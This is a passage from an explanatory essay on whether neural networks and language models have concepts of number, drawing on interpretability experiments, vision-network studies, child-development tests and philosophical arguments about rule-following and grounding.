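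The directions for text and images differed. On a scale where random directions score 0 and a format's own directions score 100, directions from the other format scored 53.2 on average. When the researchers rotated and rescaled the changes before transferring them, the score rose to 91.4. The model therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same way for both formats.

Researchers often compare brains and models using the distances between numbers in each, because the two have no directions in common. A close match shows that the numbers are arranged alike, but not that the two systems use the arrangement in the same way. For example, suppose a model puts 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) when it reads text, and at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) when it sees images. The distances are identical, so the usual measures of similarity treat the two codes as the same. But adding (1, 0) increases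 a number from text by one, while it moves a number from an image off the number line.

The pictures also contained numerals rather than groups of objects. The experiment shows that one model's number code is largely the same whether the model gets a numeral as text or as an image, but it doesn't show whether a picture of seven dots would produce the same code as the numeral 7.

### Single units and directions as levers

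To test whether concept representations affect what models write, Wu, Zhao and Chen steered models towards 24 concepts, including Paris, Einstein and freedom but no numbers. They computed each concept's direction as a difference between average activations, as with the emotion vectors. Adding the Paris direction to Llama 3.1 8B turned a story about a woman looking out at her garden into one about a view of the Eiffel Tower. At a higher strength, the model just repeated "Parisian".

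When the researchers held the unit most selective for a concept at a high value, the model's text got worse but did not become about the concept. A neuron in a brain can likewise be highly selective without being able to change a thought or a choice by itself. The model units' selectivity also shrank by more than half when the researchers measured it on new examples.

It is unclear whether larger models are easier to steer. With a common method, the effect of steering grew steadily across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But this method adds a direction at its original length, which varied from 12 to 27 per cent of the length of the model's activations, with no clear relation to model size, so the same setting had a different relative strength in each model. The researchers then set the added direction's length to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, and chose the layer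 and strength using some concepts before testing on others. Steering still worked at every size, but the growth with model size was no longer statistically significant. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling in size (95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so moderate growth remains possible.

Measurement choices also affected their search for units specific to Chinese or English. When they ranked units by estimated influence on the model's predictions, deleting the top Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but deleting the top English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked units by activity instead, the English effect was significant in seven of nine models. Only a simple probe for the latitude and longitude of cities gave consistent results everywhere. The researchers conclude that the field mainly lacks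 comparable measurements and adequate controls.

The evidence that number codes causally affect behaviour is now more direct in models than in brains. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) point out in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* that monkeys' number neurons are less well tuned when the animals make mistakes, but this is only a correlation. Juan and colleagues could replace one number with another inside a model. They also found that 13 of their 22 directions have no direct effect on the digit the model is about to write. If the model is about to write 52 and these directions are set to their values for 57, it should still write 5 but follow it with 7 instead of 2. In such tests, the second digit changed as expected 77.6 per cent of the time, so the model holds information about the whole number before it writes the first digit.

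The periodic part of the number code matters more in some language models than in others. The 11 directions that best matched periodic waves accounted for 84 per cent of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23 per cent in Gemma.

### Number units in untrained networks

Vision networks can be compared more closely with animals because they can respond to dots. Nasr and colleagues trained a network to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories of object, without teaching it anything about number, then showed it 336 images, each with 1 to 30 dots. Of the 37,632 units in its last layer for extracting features, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) were tuned to number. Their tuning curves were lopsided on a linear scale, like those of monkey neurons. Using the responses of these units, a small additional network could judge whether two images had the same number of dots with 81 per cent accuracy. The researchers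 concluded that a sense of number can arise from the ordinary workings of a visual system.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, rejected this conclusion. They argued that the researchers had used too few images for so many units, and that the same analysis would find number units in a network with random weights. Only about 376 of the 37,632 units should pass the statistical threshold by chance, so false positives alone cannot easily explain the 3,601 that passed. But Zhang and Wu were right that training is unnecessary. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an object-recognition network, and still found units tuned to number. The same group published a full study in 2021 and took the result as a clue to how newborn animals can have a sense of number.

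Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet directly:

| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Units tuned to number | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Choosing the image with more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Choosing the higher proportion of white dots when the other image has more white dots | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the last two tests. Training sharpened the tuning but slightly reduced the number of tuned units and hardly changed the ability to compare sets.

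Number-tuned units are evidence that a system has a concept of number only if they are less common in systems that lack one. An untrained network has learned nothing, yet it has about as many of these units as a trained network, so finding them in a trained network is little evidence that it has the concept. The high comparison scores are also weak evidence, because the researchers trained a separate classifier to make the comparisons.

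One could argue that the units are a foundation for number concepts, even if they are not concepts themselves. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* notes that animals also have number neurons without any training on number. The argument reasonably explains how a rough sense of numerosity begins, but the concept of seven requires much more.

### What learning adds

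The last row of the table shows that training can help when the proportion and number of dots conflict. For example, an image with three white dots out of four has a higher proportion of white dots than an image with six out of twelve, but fewer of them. Young children often make mistakes in such cases and improve as they get older. The untrained network scored no better than chance in these cases, while the trained network did better.

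Cho and colleagues found that training separated the directions for number and proportion in all 12 network designs they tested. When they changed the activations directly so that the responses to different images overlapped more, a classifier read number and proportion less accurately. Moving the two sets of directions closer together hardly affected accuracy, but removing one quantity then did more damage to the other, so accuracy alone does not show how independently a network encodes the two.

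Training on artificial images with rich patterns produced a similar separation, so photographs were not essential. A network trained only on random noise scored 72.5 per cent on the conflicting cases, better than the network trained on photographs. It scored just 56.4 per cent overall, so a good score on one test can come from a bias that happens to suit that test.

Other work also suggests that learning matters more for the code as a whole than for individual tuned units. Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, followed the network ResNet-50 through its training on photographs. The similarity between its activations for two sets came to depend on the distance and ratio between their numbers only later in training, and the human tendency to find large numbers harder to tell apart remained weak. The distance and ratio effects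 were least reliable for clip art and other varied images. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compares trained and untrained AlexNet and likewise concludes that the code for number in real scenes depends on experience.

In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) tested whether bodily experience helps a network learn to count. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist moved to each of up to ten objects in turn, and a network learned from the recordings to count the objects and predict the arm's next position. With a tenth of the training data, it counted correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for a network that had only the images. Both had previously learned to recognise objects in photographs. That earlier training raised the first network's score from 90.1 per cent but lowered the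 second's from 75.4 per cent.

The movements contributed no useful information. When the researchers shuffled the arm positions so that they no longer matched the images, accuracy was still 96.6 per cent. They conclude that predicting movement helps by constraining how the network learns. The robot's network may also have done better because it processed the images step by step and kept a running memory, whereas the networks without movement looked at one image or averaged several.

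Shangguan and colleagues found that the network resembled brains and children in several ways. As the count rose, activity increased in 28 per cent of the units in one layer and decreased in 27 per cent, both roughly logarithmically. The layer's overall state rotated by about 31 degrees with each object. The network also learned small numbers first, as children do, even when its training started with large ones, although small numbers were also more common in the data. The number line and the rotation remained when the researchers shuffled the arm positions, so a human-like code does not show that a system has connected numbers with meaningful actions.

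### Numerals without sets

Animals and infants encounter sets of things long before they encounter numerals, if they ever do. Children then learn which number words go with which sets. A language model trained only on text encounters numerals and descriptions of sets, but never sees or hears a set of things. This is the most important difference between the number codes of brains and those of models, and it can be easy to miss when their tuning curves are similar.

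Eight dots are more than four, so a network can pick up their order from the images, but the shapes of the digits 8 and 4 don't show which number is larger. Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, showed handwritten digits to an untrained network. Its units could tell the digits apart, but their tuning did not show the effects of size and distance that appear with dots. More than half of the units preferred 0 or 5. A language model can get some information about size from the length of a numeral, but it has to learn the rest from how people use numerals. Its logarithmic scale may therefore reflect the habits of writers who already understand numbers.

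Vision-language models make a direct comparison possible, because they can answer questions about sets shown in images. Fu, Li and colleagues made 10,800 images of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures, in some cases reduced to plain shapes or dots. They varied the size and spacing of the objects so that these would not always reveal the number. Seven models had to choose the right number from 12 options. Their accuracy ranged from 15.6 per cent for InternVL3-1B to 84.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

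A probe could read the number of objects from early layers of the vision component, even in models that counted badly. The strong and weak models differed mainly in the language component, where the strong ones kept this information in a readable form while the weak ones lost it before the answer. The difficulty seems to lie more in connecting a set with a numeral than in seeing the set, though the researchers acknowledge that their probes cannot establish this.

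The four strongest models were right 94.9 per cent of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 85.6 per cent for 5 to 20, and 52.2 per cent for 20 to 100. The first figure resembles people's near-perfect performance with small sets, but the other two do not fit Weber's law. Above five, each option was roughly one and a half times the one before, so a system that followed the law would be about equally accurate across both larger ranges. All the models undercounted above 50. Crowded images may explain part of this, but logarithmic spacing in a model's language component evidently does not guarantee that the model judges sets as people do.

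### Similar pressures without similar understanding

Agreement between models and brains can still reveal something about why a code takes the form it does. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of 1 to 50 squares. The networks received no information about number. Training made the following quantity as small as possible:

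D + β × |R − C|

Here D is the error in the reconstructed image, R measures how much information the network stores about the image, and C is the capacity the researchers chose. The constant β determines how strongly training keeps R close to C. The researchers then trained simple classifiers and regressions to judge number from the stored information.

Networks with more capacity judged number more precisely, with smaller Weber fractions. Those with little capacity underestimated large sets, as people do when they see a display only briefly. At the highest capacity, the Weber fraction was 0.11, slightly lower than is usual for adults. Networks with intermediate capacities covered the range of human performance on a separate comparison task.

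Limited capacity was therefore enough for a system that only had to reproduce images of sets to make human-like errors. Similar pressures may explain some of the agreement between brains and language models, since both have limited resources and encounter small numbers more often than large ones.

The same experiment shows why resemblance is poor evidence of shared understanding. A network can have the same Weber fraction as a person without being able to count out seven spoons, recognise that seven is odd, or work out that one more makes eight. Language models can often answer questions like the last two correctly, but the evidence for this is what they do with numbers, and a resemblance to number neurons adds little to it.

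## Whether a model's internal features do the work of concepts

Many philosophers start from what concepts let a thinker do, because finding features in a model that resemble number neurons does not show that the model has concepts. A person with the concept of seven can recognise seven spoons and seven steps as cases of the same number, act on that, combine the concept with others, and apply it correctly or incorrectly. Researchers can test a model for each of these abilities, and it may have only some of them.

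### Treating different cases as one

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features give language models a form of conceptual understanding. They start from the common philosophical view that understanding something means seeing how its parts or instances are connected. A text might name the Golden Gate Bridge, call it San Francisco's most famous landmark, or mention an orange bridge in California. A model predicts the next words better if it treats all three as referring to the same thing. Training therefore favours an internal state that responds to all of them, and Beckmann and Queloz consider connecting different descriptions in this way a core function of a concept.

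The same reasoning suggests that a model will lack concepts for distinctions that never affect the text. Training will teach it to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions.

Some features respond to widely varied cases. One in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Another, which Tarng and colleagues reported in 2025, responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the text face :) and to lines of code that draw eyes. The colon is related to the word "eye" only by what it stands for in the face, so this feature doesn't just detect certain words.

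The evidence for numbers is less consistent. Mistral 7B's internal code for the size of a number is partly shared between ordinary and scientific notation, but the model did no better than chance at comparing a number in one notation with a number in the other.

Beckmann and Queloz concede that models also differ from people in an important way. Nothing in training limits how many mechanisms a model develops for one task, so it ends up with what they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work at the same time. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name separately raises the score of basketball. Some of these mechanisms are general, and others are memorised answers or crude shortcuts.

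Cruder mechanisms in a model can override more accurate ones. Researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of simple arguments, but its output can be outweighed by mechanisms that respond to the subject matter. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions". People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can set these aside and look for a few principles that explain many facts, and that models do not do this in the same way.

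In 2025, Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model's weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting its training text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. This is good evidence that general and narrow mechanisms coexist in one model. So finding a feature for seven does not show that the model uses it whenever it writes about seven.

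### Making a difference to behaviour

A feature could respond to every instance of something and still have no effect on what the model does. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets out four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about that thing, and the system can use the information. Using it enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that does not break down when circumstances change slightly, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

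Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about which ink the printer had in stock. For someone finding their way around, it represents only the streets, because they don't use the information about the ink. If they use the map to soak up spilt milk, they aren't using any of its information.

Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. Yetman measures it as mutual information:

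I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If X is whether a digit from 0 to 9 is odd or even, and all ten digits are equally likely, H(X) is 1 bit. A unit that indicates the exact digit removes all of this uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about parity. A unit that indicates only whether the digit is above 4 carries about 0.03 bits, because three of the five lower digits are even and three of the five higher ones are odd. A model could hardly use that little information to tell odd from even, so whether a unit qualifies depends mostly on the other three conditions.

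*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) considers internal states that work like maps, in that the relations among the states mirror relations among things outside. For example, rats have "place cells" that are each active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, and a rat may use this pattern to plan a route.

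Such correspondences are so common that finding one proves little. It may be a coincidence, or the states may mirror something else with the same structure. For example, larger numbers lie further along the logarithmic number line in language models, but they are also generally rarer in text, so the line might represent rarity rather than size.

Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. If it does, the system should do better when the correspondence is closer. Kadlčík and colleagues came close to testing this by adjusting the four irregular number embeddings in Llama 3 1B to fit the wave pattern, after which the model made fewer addition mistakes. Yetman does not tie representation to success, since someone who always holds their map upside down still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost.

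One of the clearest cases of a state that meets all these conditions, discussed by Beckmann and Queloz, comes from the board game Othello. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move can turn over several of the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of moves. It learned to make legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had withheld from training. They could use a probe to read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent.

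At first this worked only with complicated probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if the probes classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Both groups also changed the activations to encode a different board, and the model then made moves that were legal only on that board. Near the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely less on its board representation and more on simple rules, which is another example of the motley mix.

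GPT-J's helix for addition passes similar tests, since replacing the code for one number with the code for another changes the answer to match. But representing something may not be enough to have a concept of it. Yetman takes no position on whether the representations in language models are concepts. A frog has a neural state that responds to flies and makes the frog snap at them. Many philosophers would hesitate to say that the frog has the concept of a fly, partly because it cannot use this state in any other thought.

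### Recombining the parts of a thought

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that conceptual thought must meet what he called the generality constraint. A thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, someone who can think that 7 is prime and 12 is even must also be able to think that 7 is even and 12 is prime. Both thoughts are false, but a person has to be able to consider them to reject them. Someone who had only memorised "7 is prime" as a phrase might not be able to consider them.

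Elisabeth Camp distinguished weaker and stronger versions of this requirement in 2009. In the weaker version, a thinker only has to form each combination when prompted. An animal that can represent a green fruit and a blue bug would pass if it represented a blue fruit on seeing one, even if it could never think of a blue fruit at other times or do anything useful with the thought. In the stronger version, the thinker must be able to form new combinations without a prompt.

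A language model meets the weaker version for these two thoughts if reading "12 is prime" puts it into a state that combines its codes for 12 and for being prime. To meet the stronger version, it has to produce combinations that its input does not contain. For example, to find out which even numbers are prime, it could go through 2, 4, 6 and so on, and check whether each is prime. Models that reason in writing before they answer can do this in their text, but the text doesn't show how their activations represent each step.

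Some properties of numbers may be easier for a model to recombine than others. The odd-even circle gives every number a position, so a model can read parity in the same way for 7 and 12. Primes have no such circle. A number from 11 to 99 is prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, but linear probes could hardly read the remainder after division by 7 from most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested. A model that could not detect whether a number is divisible by 7, and had not memorised the exceptions, would classify 49, 77 and 91 as prime. It could still satisfy the generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to form the thought "91 is prime" but not to judge it correctly.

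The constraint is about which thoughts a system can have, not how it stores them. A compositional medium stores thoughts in parts with fixed meanings that combine into larger wholes, as words combine into sentences. To represent whether each of 100 numbers has each of ten properties, a system with a compositional medium needs 110 parts and a way of combining them. A table could represent the same facts with 1,000 separate entries. The complete table would be just as systematic, because it would cover every combination, but it would not be compositional. Camp holds that conceptual thought requires systematic abilities but does not require a compositional medium.

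Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a compositional medium explains systematic abilities. On this view, neural networks either could not account for such abilities or could do so only by implementing a system of symbols, in which case the symbols would provide the real explanation.

Whether a lookup table is good enough depends on what counts as understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right 83 per cent of the time. The other calculates it from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and is right 76 per cent of the time. The first system understands falling objects better if understanding means performing well, but the second does if it means having the right internal model, because its equation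 contains the relation between time and distance. The table has no entry for a time that nobody has observed, so new cases are a better test of whether a system has more than a table.

For this reason, researchers test language models on combinations that they have kept out of the training data. Millière and Buckner (2026) review the results in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. If a word appears only as the subject of sentences in training, standard transformers can nearly always handle it as an object. They do much worse with new structures. In a 2022 study by Yao and Koller, transformers failed almost completely on sentences nested more deeply than any they had seen in training. Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that accidental patterns in the test data caused much of this failure. When they removed those patterns without changing what the sentences meant, performance improved significantly.

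Training can also make recombination easier. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial tasks, each with its own rules that the model had to work out from a few examples. On new tasks it was as accurate as people and made some of the same mistakes. Critics showed that it failed on trivial variations, such as tasks with more repetitions than it had seen in training. How much these failures matter depends on whether the model is compared with an ideal system of symbols or with real people, who are less reliable.

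Research on mechanisms suggests how a model might keep track of which things belong together. If a text says that Ann lives in Paris and Bo lives in Rome, the model has to remember who lives where, not just which names and cities it has read. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models do this by adding one vector to the activations for both members of a pair and a different vector for the next pair. These vectors work like matching labels and do not depend on which names or cities the text mentions. Recombination requires this kind of general mechanism, although Millière and Buckner note that philosophers still disagree about whether it amounts to a system of symbols.

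### Plus, quus and what counts as a mistake

If a concept applies to some things and not to others, it must be possible to apply it wrongly. This is hard to explain by causes alone. Suppose the frog's fly detector also responds to bees. One could say that it represents flies and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents flies-or-bees and is always right. Many philosophers decide between these interpretations by appealing to function. If evolution selected the detector because it helped frogs catch flies, then responding to a bee is an error. Mollo and Millière argue that training is also a selection process, so it can give a model's internal states functions too.

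Once there is a standard of correctness, researchers can test whether a misrepresentation caused a particular mistake. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the model's activations encode the subject as plural, researchers can change those activations to encode it as singular. If the model then writes the right verb, that is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject.

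Saul Kripke raised a deeper problem in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models. In Kripke's example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says that this person has always meant quus by "plus". Quus is a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

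| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All of the person's past answers fit both rules, so they cannot show that the person should now answer 125. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that the person meant addition and not quus. The same question arises for every word, since people have used each word only a finite number of times.

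Examining a machine's inner workings does not solve the puzzle, because its mechanism determines what it will answer, not what it should answer. For example, GPT-J's wrong answers to two-digit sums are often too low by exactly ten. We could describe it as an adding machine that makes mistakes, or as a machine that flawlessly computes a slightly different function. Both descriptions fit the same weights, but we can call the answers mistakes only if we assume that GPT-J should be adding. Every physical machine also has limited memory, so its mechanism does not settle what the answer should be for numbers too long for it to handle.

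Appealing to the machine's training doesn't obviously help either. If all the sums in training use numbers below 57, a network that computes quus will score as well as one that computes plus. Training may favour the simpler of two mechanisms, as the penalty on large weights did in the network that learned to add modulo 113. That would explain why a network adds, but it wouldn't make addition the correct rule for it to follow.

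Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, who have also done only a finite number of sums, have finite brains and make mistakes. Recording the neurons that respond to addition would not reveal whether a patient meant plus or quus. If the puzzle shows that language models lack the concept of addition, it shows that people lack it too.

Kripke's own answer is that 125 is right because it stands up to correction by a community of people who use the word "plus". Barman and colleagues see a difference between people and models, because other speakers continually hold a person to the rule, while a benchmark compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgments. But Beckmann and Queloz point out that people also judge models' answers during training and after release. If being open to correction by others is enough, models seem to meet this condition.

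### Testing whether models follow a rule

Barman and colleagues conclude from the puzzle that good results on a fixed set of problems do not show that a model has learned the underlying rule. They therefore tested whether ten open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, could state a rule in general form and keep applying it as the numbers changed.

One test used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as a formula, (a − b − c) × d. It then had to apply its own formula to a second problem with the same structure, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The right answer is $3,485.

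| Test | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the second problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Solving it with the model's own formula | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| The same with a wider range of numbers | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The two models seem equally good until they have to use a general formula. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of the first problems. It applied the formula correctly to 181 of the second problems with ordinary numbers, but to only 90 with numbers from the wider range. Since the formula was right in all these cases, the extra failures may show that the model is bad at arithmetic with awkward numbers more than that it lacks the concept. A person without a calculator might also know the formula and get the answer wrong.

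In another test, the researchers gave the models a procedure for adding two numbers that repeats the same step for each column of digits. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 to 39 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero. Barman and colleagues argue that if a system had mastered a rule, its accuracy would decline gradually rather than collapse.

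If errors are occasional slips, equally likely at every step, a model that gets 90 per cent of five-digit sums right should get 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B did only somewhat worse than this. The expected figure for Llama is about 25 per cent, so its fall to zero needs another explanation.

The models' written steps are stronger evidence against rule-following than their falling accuracy. Qwen3-32B gave the right answer to 90 of the 100 five-digit sums, but only 24 of those answers came with entirely correct intermediate steps. It apparently got most of its answers without following the procedure it had been given. Similarly, in a set of yes-or-no geometry problems, only two of the models gave sound working for nearly all their correct answers, although the researchers had supplied the rule.

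These tests show that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has followed a particular rule. They cannot refute Kripke's sceptic, because even a model that added 35-digit numbers perfectly would have done only a finite number of sums. The researchers also told the models which quantities to treat as variables, which is part of forming an abstract rule. The results provide little evidence about the strongest models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May.

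### Defining a concept and using it

People who can define a concept can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that language models often fail to apply concepts they can define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it did not. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

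They explain the problem using what they call a keystone, a small set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write the wrong kind of poem. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, they may pass an exam designed for people without understanding the subject.

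Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Average failure rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether something is an example | 28% | 24% | 33% |
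| Producing an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing something so that it is or isn't an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper gives an error rate of 55 per cent for the first task because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 100 per cent. The table shows the undoubled share.

The researchers also tested whether each model had an unusual but consistent idea of a concept or contradicted itself. They asked the model to produce an example or a non-example of the concept, then asked it in a separate conversation to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. The average was 11 per cent. Models that contradict themselves this often do not have a stable concept that merely differs from ours. The low rate for o3-mini suggests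 that not all language models have this problem.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they cannot apply. It criticises Mancoridis and colleagues for doubling some of the rates and for not giving people the same tasks. The post's corrected table gives the wrong rates for producing and editing examples, because it halves figures that the researchers had not doubled. But the missing comparison with people is a serious gap. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about the poem, and they offer examples of mistakes that people who understood the concepts would not make. They did not measure how often people make these mistakes.

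They partly answer the point about memorised definitions with a further analysis, in which a model passed only if it had also judged several examples correctly. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further examples. In people, we would expect a few correct uses to predict later ones much better.

A January talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), argues more broadly that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns point to aspects of human thought that may be essential to what we mean by "concept". When a person succeeds at one task, we normally infer that they will succeed at related ones. We cannot infer this for a model with an unfamiliar pattern of mistakes, although the pattern does not prove that the model lacks a concept. The talk recommends drawing on the tests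 that scientists have developed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries.

### How psychologists test whether a child knows "five"

To find out whether a child understands "five", psychologists commonly use a task called Give-N, in which they ask the child to hand over five toys from a pile. They do not ask for a definition or accept reciting the number words as evidence. A child passes if they usually give five when asked for five and do not usually give five when asked for other numbers. The second condition rules out a child who grabs a handful that happens to contain five. The girl who gave her father three crackers when he asked for two would fail this test for "two".

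A child can pass without knowing everything about five. In another task, the experimenter puts five toys in a box, adds one, and asks whether there are now six or seven. Some children who can hand over any number of toys still get this wrong. They know which sets "five" applies to, but not yet that each number word stands for one more than the word before.

By these standards, a correct definition is too weak to be the main evidence that a model has a concept. Give-N requires the child to use the number word and checks that they use it consistently. It also works well because children learn the number words in a predictable order, so a child who can give five toys can almost always give three. We know of no such order for language models. A model that compares ordinary numerals correctly may fail when one of them is in scientific notation, so researchers have to test each ability separately.

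A researcher could adapt Give-N for a text-only model by asking for five asterisks. The model might pass just because a row of five asterisks is common in its training text, so a better version would ask for many different things in unusual numbers and check that the answers agree. Passing would show that the model can use "five" consistently in text, whereas a child who hands over five crackers has also connected the word with things outside language.

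## Whether a model trained on text can have concepts of things and of numbers

Many philosophers hold that concepts need some connection with things outside language, because a concept has to be about something. A language model trained only on text processes the word "cracker" many thousands of times during training without any direct contact with crackers.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared systems that only manipulate symbols to someone with no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words that need defining. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models seem to face the same difficulty, although they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. If a model relates vectors only to other vectors, it is unclear what, besides people's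 interpretation, could make a vector stand for dogs or rainstorms.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways. Its replies may be convincing, but it could not recognize a coconut, and intuitively it means nothing by the signal for "coconut".

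### Butlin's argument from function

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin gave a more precise version of the objection, which Millière and Buckner cite in their survey. His version depends on what a system is for rather than on what it has seen or touched.

To understand "I have a rash", a machine needs a concept that refers to the same thing as the word "rash". It must therefore be able to represent rashes and to recombine that representation with others, as the generality constraint requires. Butlin holds that an internal state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it. The function of each part depends on the function of the whole system. Evolution or a designer gives a system parts that carry information so that it can adjust its behaviour to whatever affects its success. We can therefore work out what a system probably represents by asking what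 information it needs to do its job.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, only to produce likely continuations of text. Butlin argued that this task required information about which words tend to follow which, and perhaps about grammar, but not about skin. On this argument, GPT-3 could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself, so it lacked the concept.

An obvious objection is that GPT-3 knew many facts. It correctly answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in one trivia test without being given any helpful text. Butlin replied that true sentences are often common. GPT-3 could have named the king before John by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are frequent, without representing anything about the kings. Butlin preferred this explanation because we should expect GPT-3 to repeat popular misconceptions too.

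On Butlin's view, using GPT-3 for jobs other than continuing text also doesn't change what its states represent. Only a system's proper functions determine that. A device's proper function is the performance that its makers intended and that guided how they made or modified it. Opening paint tins is not a screwdriver's proper function, for example, because that use is not why the screwdriver has its shape.

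One can challenge the inference from GPT-3's job to the information it needed. The small model trained on Othello moves also had a purely textual job, yet it developed states that track the board, because tracking the board helps to predict the next move. If training kept those states for that reason, they have the function of representing the board. A defender of Butlin could reply that Othello is unusual, because the list of moves completely determines the board, so information about the board is also information about the text. What someone writes about their skin does not determine its state.

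### Concepts borrowed through language

Butlin did not think that dealing only in text was itself the problem. A medical chatbot might converse with a user, infer a likely diagnosis and recommend what to do. It too would receive and produce only text, but its success would depend on whether the user had a red patch of skin on one calf. Representing skin, redness and rashes would therefore be useful for its task.

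It would still have no experience of any of these. To explain how it could share our concepts, Butlin appealed to social externalism, the theory that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on how other people use the associated word. In a well-known example by Tyler Burge, a man suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints, but it is still about arthritis, because he uses the word as part of a community whose doctors know what arthritis is.

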